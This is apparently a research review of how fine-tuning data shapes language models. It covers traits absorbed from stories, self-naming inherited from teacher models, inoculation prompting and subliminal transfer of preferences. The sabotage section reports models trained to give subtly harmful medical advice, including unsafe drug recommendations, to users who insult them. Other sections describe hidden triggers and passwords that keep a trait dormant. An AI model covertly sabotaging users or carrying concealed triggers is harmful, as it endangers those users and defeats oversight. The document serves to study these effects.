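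They tried the same design with moral beliefs. In these stories, one character argues that either future generations or people alive today should come first. When the elite characters took the future-focused side, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time. The rate was 21.1% when they took the other side and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

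In a second test, the model chose between two charities. The original GPT-4.1 gave the future-focused charity a probability of 16.3%. Training on stories in which the characters from elite universities were future-focused raised this to 71.8%, but a control with randomly assigned universities raised it to 69.2%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from training on the debates themselves, and without the control it could have been mistaken for an effect of prestige. The universities had a larger effect when the elite characters were present-focused, which lowered the probability to 44.8%, compared with 69.2% in the control.

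### Sabotage after an insult, and a liking for spreadsheets

A model that learns to say "bees" after "don't" may have learned little more than a word pattern. *Story Imprinting* also reports two companion experiments with traits that a reader has to infer. Neither trait is a neutral tracer, but the experiments show how much the Assistant can absorb from a character.

In one set of stories, a help-seeker suddenly insults a knowledgeable helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers put 100 of these stories in a dataset of 6,000, and everyone in the rest is polite. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The test topics included medicine and finance, on which the stories contain no advice. A model trained only on the polite stories gave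 harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

Some of that 16% may be the model backing down to please the user rather than sabotage, since a user who insults the Assistant appears to reject its advice. The researchers ran a stricter test with fixed messages. In one scenario, the user mentions a serious allergic reaction to naproxen, later insults the Assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories made almost no unsafe recommendations in this test, while one trained on 2,000 made them between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. So 2,000 stories, a third of the dataset, were clearly enough to teach GPT-4.1 sabotage, but the evidence that 100 were enough is weaker than the 16% figure suggests.

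Kimi-K2.6 seemed to learn more from 100 stories. It gave harmful advice to rude users 18.6% of the time in the conversations and between 3.2% and 21.5% of the time in the fixed scenarios. Its results were also noisier, with even the version trained only on polite stories recommending ibuprofen to 12.6% of rude users.

The second companion experiment takes advantage of writing the dialogue before the narration. The helpers give competent advice about spreadsheets and about personal troubles, and never say which they prefer. Only the narration hints at it, through a hand that reaches eagerly for the keyboard or pauses above it. Two judge models removed any story in which the narrator named the preference outright. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between pairs of tasks:

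| Training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No story shows a character choosing between tasks, so the model had to generalise from body language to stating a choice. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which do not appear in the stories, though the apparent dislike had little effect there. The same method made Kimi-K2.6 prefer Latin to botany, or botany to Latin.

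GPT-4.1's results were less clear. It chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training, 67% after training on stories in which the helper seemed to like them, and 19% after training on stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them. But training on stories with no hint of a preference also made it choose spreadsheets much less often, so the drop from 24% to 19% is not evidence that it learned the dislike from the stories.

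### Do the stories contradict persona selection?

The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model, which holds that fine-tuning shifts weight among characters learned in pretraining. They argue that the stories are about other people, so they give no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. They also find it hard to think of a character in ordinary text who responds to a prohibition by talking about bees, so there was presumably no such persona to select.

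*Story Imprinting* proposes that training links bees to the model's internal state at the point in a story when a character has just heard "don't do X". That state reflects the whole scene, including how helpful the character has been. When a user says "don't do X" in a chat, bees become more likely the closer the model's state is to the one in the stories. A friendly helper in a story leaves the model in a state closer to that of an ordinary chat than a dismissive character does.

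A defender of persona selection has a good answer to the point about bees. Marks and colleagues accept that training can teach the Assistant things that no character in pretraining knew, such as the special syntax that Anthropic's models use to operate software tools.

The point about other people is harder to answer. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. A defender could cite this experiment because it shows that third-person text can shape a persona, but its training statements named the assistant and the stories never do.

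The defender also can't rely on the argument that the stories are evidence about the Assistant because it writes them during training. The same author writes about both bees and crows, and the effect also occurs in base models that learned the stories without an Assistant.

The best defence of the theory is probably that the model learns something general, such as "helpful people talk about bees when told not to do something", and applies it to the Assistant because the Assistant is helpful. This is plausible, but it adds the assumption that traits spread between similar characters, which requires an account of similarity. The internal-state explanation has the same gap because its proponents do not say how to measure the closeness of two states. Until someone does, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, and we could not have used either to predict that universities matter.

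Stories about AI characters might distinguish these explanations. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to draw on the AIs in its training text, and therefore recommend adding stories about admirable ones. If they are right, a habit should pass more readily from a fictional AI than from a fictional human. *Story Imprinting* reports no significant difference in preliminary experiments. It gives no figures, so this is not yet strong evidence, but it is harder to reconcile with persona selection than the bees are.

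### The writer's name as a tracer

Some training data contains tracers that no researcher planted. Developers often train one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. If the student then calls itself by the teacher's name, the name shows where the answers came from.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a forum post, reports that a model can start claiming to be its teacher even when the teacher's answers never mention the teacher. The experiment used various teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday requests, after a filter had removed anything that referred to AI models or companies. OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after training on a control set of human-written answers and 52.8% after training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Answers from GPT-4o raised the rate at which it claimed to be GPT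 from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

The likely reason is that recent pretraining text contains many conversations with chatbots, labelled with their names. A model trained on them learns how Claude writes, and that a chatbot that writes this way calls itself Claude. This fits persona selection fairly well. It also explains why students tended to name older, more widely discussed versions than the one whose outputs they were trained on, and why Pythia, an older model, didn't pick up the GPT name from GPT-4o's answers.

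The name a model gives itself is a poorer tracer than bees because a model can claim to be GPT without being fine-tuned on GPT's answers. OLMo-3-32B claimed to be GPT 25.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, and training on human answers alone raised this to 45.5%. The experiment also used only one training run per condition. Asking a model its name may therefore be an unreliable way to detect whether a company copied a rival's model.

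A model can adopt another model's name without adopting its views. A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but all five of its answers about Taiwan called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude's were noncommittal.

To test whether the name depends on writing style, the experimenter had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have many cities") and remove the formatting. This eliminated nearly all of the effect in two of the three students tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content must also have contributed.

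If a student learns its teacher's name from the teacher's writing style, having one teacher imitate another should confuse the student about which name to claim. Follow-up experiments tested this by having GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imitate one another, giving the teacher either the name of the model to imitate or three of its answers. The students' writing moved about 11 percentage points towards the imitated model, as measured by a classifier trained to tell the three apart. But their rate of claiming to be the imitated model changed by only 0.3 points on average, and they still claimed the real teacher's name more often than students trained on human answers did. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again a partial exception, particularly when Gemini imitated Claude.

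In 35 of the 36 trained students, the program still found more of the real writer's style than of the imitated model's. The students may therefore have taken the real writer's name because they still wrote mostly like that writer. This means the results don't establish that a teacher leaves a hidden trace that remains however well it imitates another model. Only a much more convincing imitation could show whether the name a student takes depends on the style of the training text or on its source.

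## Separating two neutral traits taught by the same examples

Models often learn more from training examples than developers intend. Suppose every answer in a dataset is a haiku that mentions blue, and a developer wants the model to learn the haiku form but not the mentions of blue. Discarding the answers that mention blue would leave nothing to train on, and rewriting them all could be expensive. Researchers use the term "selective learning" for the problem of getting a model to pick up one trait from the data but not the other.

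In practice, the unwanted trait is usually a fault, such as flattery in otherwise good answers. But a neutral pair is a better test of the remedies, because neither trait suggests a character who would also have the other. Researchers have most often paired a foreign language with capital letters.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite worked solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capitals, and discarded any that a judge model marked incorrect. After fine-tuning on the remaining solutions, GPT-4.1 learned both habits and carried them over to everyday requests unrelated to maths.

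Their remedy, inoculation prompting, has four steps:

1. Decide which trait is unwanted, for example Spanish.
2. Add a system prompt that requests it, such as "You always speak in Spanish", to every training example, and leave the questions and answers alone.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the prompt and test the model.

After training with a prompt that asked for Spanish, GPT-4.1 almost never answered 100 everyday requests in Spanish. It still often wrote in capitals, though less often than without the prompt. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish without the capitals. Every training answer was in capitalised Spanish, so the model had separated two habits it had only seen together.

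Tan and colleagues give exact rates for a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 examples and tested with two system prompts. One described a helpful assistant, and the other added an instruction to be concise.

| Training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals (concise) | Spanish without capitals (concise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
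| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The table counts only answers that show exactly one of the traits. The figures in the first row are low because that model's answers usually showed both.

Inoculation against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculation against Spanish gave the intended result, capitalised English, in 75% of answers with the concise test prompt but only 35% with the plain one. Another 61% of answers to the plain prompt were neither capitalised English nor uncapitalised Spanish. They could be ordinary English, which would mean the model had lost the capitals as well, or capitalised Spanish, which would mean the inoculation had failed. Tan and colleagues say that inoculating Qwen against Spanish did not impair its capitals, but the results with the concise prompt support this better than those with the plain prompt.

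The researchers also tried data in which the two traits never occur together. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and GPT-4.1 learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they inoculated only the Spanish half, by adding a request for Spanish, the model reliably spoke French. Inoculating the French half had the opposite effect. Qwen behaved similarly with German and Spanish. Within 50 training steps, it gave high probability to answers in whichever language they had not inoculated.

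This task is easier than the first. In the German and Spanish version, for example, the uninoculated half came with an ordinary prompt about a helpful assistant, so the training data included direct examples of which language to use when nobody asks for one. The capitalised Spanish data contains no such examples, which makes the result with co-occurring traits more impressive.

### Why a model might learn less of what it expects

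Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted trait unsurprising. If the prompt already makes the model likely to respond in Spanish, training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general.

The arithmetic of training shows how this could happen. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For each token in a training answer, the training algorithm pushes candidate j's score by an amount proportional to

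yⱼ − pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability the model gave that candidate, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A wrong candidate is therefore pushed down in proportion to how likely the model thought it was.

The word "VENDIÓ" ("sold") appears in one of the maths solutions. This example treats it as a single token and uses invented probabilities. Without a prompt, the model gives "sold" a probability of 0.90 and "vendió" 0.01, so training mainly lowers the probability of the English word, which teaches Spanish. With the Spanish prompt, "sold" gets 0.01 and "vendió" 0.90, so training mainly lowers the probability of the lower-case "vendió", which teaches capitals.

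Tan and colleagues looked for this pattern during training by asking Qwen ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common name for H2O. When they inoculated against Spanish, the probability of "WATER" rose to almost 1, while the probability of "Agua" soon stopped rising. When they inoculated against capitals, the results reversed.

In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen to write in capitals when prompted with "You are Alice" and in Spanish when prompted with "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish using one of these prompts. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice" was a weaker inoculation against capitals. With that prompt, the average log-probability of ordinary Spanish answers levelled off at about −5, equivalent to a probability of 0.7%.

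In another version, the first round of training taught the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, and the second round used only German answers. When the second round used the prompt "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When it used "You are a helpful assistant", the model spoke German even as Bob. Without the first round, "You are Alice" no longer stopped the German from spreading to Bob. The prompt was the same, so its learned meaning seems to have mattered. But without the first round, the model also hadn't been trained to speak Spanish as Bob, so the comparison isn't perfect.

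### When a fixed prompt suppresses both traits

Conditionalization may instead explain some of these results. A model trained on capitalised Spanish under one fixed prompt may learn to write that way only when it sees the prompt. Removing the prompt for the test would then reduce both traits, and a researcher who measured only Spanish would think the method had worked. The same pattern kept misalignment hidden in models trained on the educational version of the insecure code. The prompt doesn't need to mention either trait, since any text that appears in every training example could have the same effect.

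In February 2026, two of Tan's co-authors published a replication of seven earlier setups to see how much this matters. In one setup, they had a model answer about 10,000 requests with two traits at once, such as French and playful, or poetic and sceptical. They then trained Qwen2.5 on the answers, putting different instructions before the requests.

A fixed inoculation prompt, which requested the unwanted trait, suppressed both traits. An irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about bismuth, suppressed some traits partly or completely. When the researchers dropped the neutral instruction they normally used in testing, both prompts fully suppressed both traits. But when they replaced the fixed request with thousands of rewordings, the model recovered most of the wanted trait and only a little of the unwanted one. This fits the idea that the fixed wording had acted as a trigger.

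In their capitalised Spanish setup, a fixed inoculation prompt again suppressed both traits, but irrelevant prompts made both spread slightly more to everyday requests, and nobody has explained why. Here and in most of the other setups, rewording the request restored the wanted trait but also some of the unwanted one. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which draws its inoculation prompts at random from a small bank, likewise finds that smaller banks give better protection.

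Fixed inoculation prompts clearly reduced both traits in five of the seven setups and moderately reduced them in a sixth. The results for the seventh, a coding task, were inconclusive. These experiments used fairly weak models and one training run per result. The two researchers think that inoculation, when it works well, mostly does what its inventors claimed, but that conditionalization accounts for some of the effect, though they could not determine how much.

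A neutral pair shows this problem clearly because the two traits can vary independently. In a typical experiment on harmful data, the wanted trait is a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, and the unwanted trait is the broad misalignment that follows from it. If both fall, it is hard to tell whether the prompt suppressed them separately or the model learned less from the data. A prompt that requests bad medical advice covers everything the dataset teaches, which leaves the model little to learn, whereas "You always speak in Spanish" covers only one of the two traits in a neutral dataset.

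Suppose training with a neutral prompt produces Spanish in 90% of answers and capitals in 90%, while training with a request for Spanish produces Spanish in 10% and capitals in 60%. The 30-point fall in capitals estimates the general suppression. Spanish falls by 80 points, so about 50 of those points are specific to the trait the prompt named. This assumes that general suppression affects both traits equally, which the researcher can check by repeating the experiment with a request for capitals.

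Some pairs of neutral traits are less suitable than others. When the researchers asked a model for playful answers in French, only about three-quarters were in French, so the training data taught French less consistently.

### Showing the model what to do without the prompt

If training with a fixed prompt makes both traits depend on that prompt, one solution is to include some training examples without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method called stratified inoculation prompting. The method needs a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

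In their version of the toy pair, French is wanted and capitals are not. They repeat 250 clean answers in ordinary French about five times each, to make up a quarter of the roughly 5,000 training examples. The rest are French answers in capitals, each with the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS".

The clean answers are paired with prompts that do not ask for capitals. Some of these prompts are neutral, some state an irrelevant fact, some ask for the opposite, and some tell the model to reject the capitals instruction. The examples in an earlier web version by Dymkiewicz and colleagues include a sentence about where snow leopards live and a request for lower-case letters only.

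They compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, with three runs of each:

| Training | French | Capitals | Capitals under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% clean | 32.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Standard inoculation, 5% clean | 52.9 | 11.5 | 31.1 |
| Stratified inoculation | 71.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Only the 250 clean answers, once | 63.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Only the 250 clean answers, repeated | 69.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
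| About 5,000 different clean answers | 67.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The French column is a judge's average score out of 100. The other columns give the percentage of letters that are capitals, about 5% in ordinary text. The last column averages results across six kinds of test prompt that do not request capitals, some of which forbid them. After standard inoculation, capitals came back under these prompts, a problem the researchers call leakage. Stratified inoculation almost eliminated the leakage.

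In a further comparison, the researchers kept the 250 clean answers, without repeating them, and changed only their prompts. Replacing the request for capitals with a single neutral prompt raised the French score from 52.9 to 64.8 but barely reduced leakage, from 31.4 to 28.9. Using varied prompts left the French score at about the same level (65.9) and cut leakage to 9.8. The model therefore needed only a few examples to learn that French does not depend on the prompt, but it needed examples with varied prompts to learn when not to use capitals. This is good evidence that standard inoculation had made some of the French depend on its prompt.

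Varied prompts don't always help as much. In the researchers' other fully neutral pair, statements of confidence and a poetic style, leakage was higher with varied prompts (24.4) than with standard inoculation (19.8). It fell to 14.1 only when they also repeated the clean examples.

For this pair, training on only the 250 clean answers, which made up 5% of the data, worked almost as well as stratified inoculation. Repeating them to match the size of the full dataset gave a French score of 69.1 and slightly less leakage than stratified inoculation. Stratified inoculation had a clearer advantage in some pairs that mixed a neutral trait with harmful advice, where a small clean set taught the wanted trait poorly or repetition damaged the model's answers.

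In another test, the researchers filled the clean tenth of a dataset with answers that were neither French nor in capitals. The other nine-tenths were in French and in capitals, but under an ordinary prompt the model's French score was 2, the same as before training. When the clean tenth was in French, the score was between 61 and 69, even when those answers were to maths problems rather than general requests. Without the inoculation prompt, the model's answers resembled the clean examples, and the rest of the dataset had almost no effect on them.

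This makes it important to choose the clean examples carefully. When the researchers replaced 5% of them, about a dozen answers, with unclean ones, average leakage across their six pairs of traits rose from 22.4 to 29.7. When they replaced 50%, it reached 58.9. The opposite mistake, inoculating an answer that was already clean, did almost no harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when developers are unsure about an example.

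The unwanted trait can also still be triggered. With the exact training prompt, the French model wrote 90.6% of its letters in capitals. With differently worded requests for capitals, the figure was 14.0%, so the habit depended more on the prompt's exact wording than on its meaning. Replacing some of the capitalised answers paired with that prompt with clean ones weakens the link roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Dymkiewicz and colleagues can also make the trait depend on a password, which a company could remove from users' messages.

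Other triggers can have the same weakness as a fixed request. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which attaches the unwanted trait to an invented word, reports that part of the wanted trait also became attached to the word. In its worst case, a pair that included harmful financial advice, the wanted trait appeared in 7.8% of answers, compared with 47.2% for stratified inoculation.

### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

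A prompt can only inoculate against something the model can already do when asked. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoid this limit by supplying the unwanted trait through a LoRA, the small set of extra weights described earlier. For French and capitals, they first train one adapter on general answers in capitals. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on French answers in capitals. During this second stage, the model uses

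W + sB₁A₁ + sB₂A₂

in place of each original weight matrix W, and training changes only B₂ and A₂. Because the first adapter already produces capitals, the second has less need to learn them. Finally, the researchers discard the first adapter and keep W + sB₂A₂.

They also tried two versions with gates, which are small trainable functions that adjust the adapters' strength for each token. One version weakens the first adapter where it isn't useful. The other also strengthens the second adapter when it weakens the first, and vice versa.

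One neutral test used a cipher that the model could not write on request. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9 and so on, so "chat", French for "cat", becomes "jpjd". All 50,000 training answers were French text written in this cipher, and none contained a readable French word. Models trained with any of the three kinds of adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not keep the cipher out of the models' answers.

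Two controls help explain why adapters work. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, but less than the correct adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues think this may be conditionalization again, with the second adapter learning habits that work only when the first is present.

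Adapters also left fewer accidental triggers. After standard inoculation in the French and capitals setup and two others, models showed the unwanted trait under prompts that only resembled the training prompt, or even negated it. The simple adapter added no such triggers, the one-gate version added some weak ones for capitals, and the opposing-gates version added clearly visible ones.

However, the simple adapter kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, on average over nine setups. The gated versions kept more of it but suppressed the unwanted trait less. The confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied a lot between setups, so these averages are a poor guide to which method will work best on a new dataset. Training the first adapter also requires a separate dataset that shows only the unwanted trait. This dataset can cover quite different subjects, since adapters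 trained on other material suppressed the trait about as well as those trained on matching questions.

### What the toy pair has settled

The experiments with Spanish, French and capitals leave little doubt that changing the training prompt can separate two traits that always appear together in the training examples. This worked for either trait, in both GPT-4.1 and a much smaller open model. Experiments with the pair also show that the suppressed trait doesn't disappear. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) now uses the same capitals trait to study which prompts bring a suppressed trait back.

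Researchers still disagree about how much inoculation harms the wanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen inoculated against capitals answered in ordinary Spanish 96% to 100% of the time, which suggests little or no harm. The replication used a similar dataset and found that a fixed prompt suppressed both traits. Neither result is obviously wrong, but the replication relied on single training runs, so it is harder to tell whether the disagreement is real or due to chance.

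The figures from Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that whether inoculation harms or helps the wanted trait also depends on the comparison. Qwen trained only on capitalised French with inoculation scored 53.3 for French, well below the 67.1 it reached after training on clean French, so inoculation appears to have weakened the trait. But the same capitalised data without inoculation gave a score of only 27.5, and compared with that, inoculation nearly doubled the score. The score without inoculation may be low because learning capitals interfered with learning French, or because the judge gave capitalised French lower marks.

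It is also unclear whether adapters remove the unwanted trait or only make its trigger harder to find. Discarding the first adapter removes the most obvious trigger, and an automated search for others found none in two setups where the unwanted trait was misalignment. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. An independent test would be particularly useful because Tan and Riché co-authored the original paper and both refinements, and Riché also worked on the replication.

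## Animal, tree and colour preferences passed on through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from text in which no reader can find it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In a capitalised Spanish answer, by contrast, a reader can see both of the habits it might teach. The students that began calling themselves Claude after training on Claude's answers may be an example of subliminal learning, though Claude's prose has a recognisable style. The standard demonstration uses lists of numbers instead of prose.

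### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt that says it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences.
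3. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these answers, without the owl prompt.

The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training. To check whether number lists of any kind would have changed the student's answers, the researchers train a control student on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl prompt. The main experiments covered five animals and five trees.

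This result is easy to interpret because the preference is arbitrary. A number such as 347 has no obvious association with owls that could carry the trait. The answer is a single word that a text search can count, and the other animals serve as comparisons. A misaligned teacher is harder to study because some numbers have sinister associations. Nature Asia reports that students of such a teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers had filtered out those numbers, but a sceptic can suspect that the filter missed a few.

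In Scientific American, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised a similar suspicion about the whole study. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the trait behind them better than chance. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) gives this reply some support. Its simple classifier, trained to separate the lists of a teacher with a panda preference from those of a control, scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

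The same reproduction confirmed the main finding on Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect was uneven. When the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the student trained on its numbers named that animal less often than the control student did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, against 0.06% for the control. Training also reduced Qwen's share of proper answers to the animal questions from about 99% to about 50%, so a low rate for some animal may partly reflect the student's failure to answer normally.

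### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that a student with the same starting parameters as its teacher will tend to move in the teacher's direction whatever text it imitates. Write f(θ, x) for the scores that a model with parameters θ gives to the possible outputs after an input x. Both models start at θ₀. The core of the argument is then:

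1. The teacher takes one small training step towards liking owls, to θ₀ + εδ. Here δ is the direction of the step and ε its small size.
2. On any input x, this changes the teacher's scores by about εJ(x)δ, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each parameter affects each score.
3. The student, still at θ₀, takes a step to match the teacher's scores on x. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its influence on the mismatch, so the student moves by about ηεJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ, where η is its learning rate.
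4. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply by δ:

δ · (student's step) ≈ ηε‖J(x)δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the teacher's step changed the teacher's scores on x at all, even if x has nothing to do with owls. The direction δ reduced the teacher's error on its owl training, so the student's step reduces that error too.

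An invented model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is ax₁ + bx₂. The owl question is the input (0, 1), so the model's preference for owls is b. The teacher raises b by 0.1, which also raises its output on an unrelated input, (3, 1), by 0.1. The student trains only on that unrelated input. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises a by 0.03 and b by 0.01, which matches the teacher's output (3 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.1). It has acquired a tenth of the teacher's new preference for owls without training on the owl question. If the student trains on (3, −1) instead, where the teacher's output falls by 0.1, it lowers a by 0.03 but still raises b by 0.01.

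This argument requires a shared starting point. If the student's a started 0.1 below the teacher's, the student's output on (3, −1) would be 0.2 too low, mostly for reasons unrelated to owls, and the correction would lower b by 0.02.

The theorem also assumes that both steps are small, that the student uses plain gradient descent and that it learns from the teacher's full scores. Real experiments break most of these assumptions. The teacher usually gets its preference from a prompt instead of a training step, the student sees a filtered sample of the teacher's outputs, and training takes hundreds of steps with a more complicated optimizer. The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the effect, and the student may move too little towards the teacher to change any answer. It is best read as an explanation of why the effect is possible. It shows that a shared start is enough under ideal conditions,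 but not that it is necessary.

### Teachers and students from different base models

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which part of "the same model" matters. They used small base models, Pythia and OLMo, in versions that differ in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data or the data itself. The released Pythia versions that were meant to differ only in their starting parameters turned out not to, so the researchers retrained two themselves. They trained students on number lists under many different settings and counted how many ended up giving the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

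| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The share in the middle column would rarely exceed 5% by chance. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes a very large difference. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the students' general language ability, so it may overstate what would happen in ordinary use.

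Transfer could also depend on which model was the teacher. In experiments where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, the smallest Pythia passed a preference for bears to every larger version up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A failed transfer between two models is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the opposite direction. The theorem does not predict this asymmetry.

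Part of the explanation may be that the signal is sometimes simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had no order and no connection to the prompts, yet they preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers across answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the frequencies probably matter more in some models than in others.

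Researchers also disagree about what to count as subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used ordinary prose instead of numbers. They had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday requests as concisely as possible while favouring Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They then removed revealing answers with about a hundred search patterns for each subject. The positive sentiment passed to models from other families.

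Critics say this is a different effect from subliminal learning, because prose that never mentions Catholicism may still favour gold or other things people associate with the Church, and any model that knows the association can learn from it. They would reserve the term for links that exist only inside a particular model. Others reply that in both cases many small influences, each only loosely related to the target, add up to a large one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and judge models can often identify the preference in the prose data, which favours the critics. But Tang and colleagues' number lists also passed preferences between different models, and a reader could not connect the frequency of 347 in a list with owls. Data can therefore be unreadable without being specific to one model, and experimenters should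 say which property they mean.

### What changes inside the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the owl prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. The vector makes the model favour owls and also happens to change which numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar vector, so it comes to favour owls too. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its new preference.

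This account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. The researchers extracted vectors for 16 animals and added each to the untrained Qwen model. Animals whose vectors changed the model's stated favourite tended to be the ones whose preferences transferred through number data (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and preferences for those animals did not transfer.

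Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether a model's preference for an animal is passed on through numbers related in meaning to that animal. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, adding random noise to the model's parameters should weaken the transfer. The researchers used a noisy copy of a model as both teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental links matter more than meaningful ones, but the test is not decisive because noise might also make a model easier to change in general.

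Their results only partly fit the steering-vector account. Students learned the vector when it had been added to their teacher but not when the teacher had been prompted instead, although they acquired the preference equally well in both cases. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two research groups extracted their vectors differently, one from the owl-style prompt and the other from requests such as "Tell me about cats".

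Researchers have also disputed how training settings affect transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues showed that this peak came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 number lists named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect is not an artifact of LoRA, though LoRA produces it with far less data.

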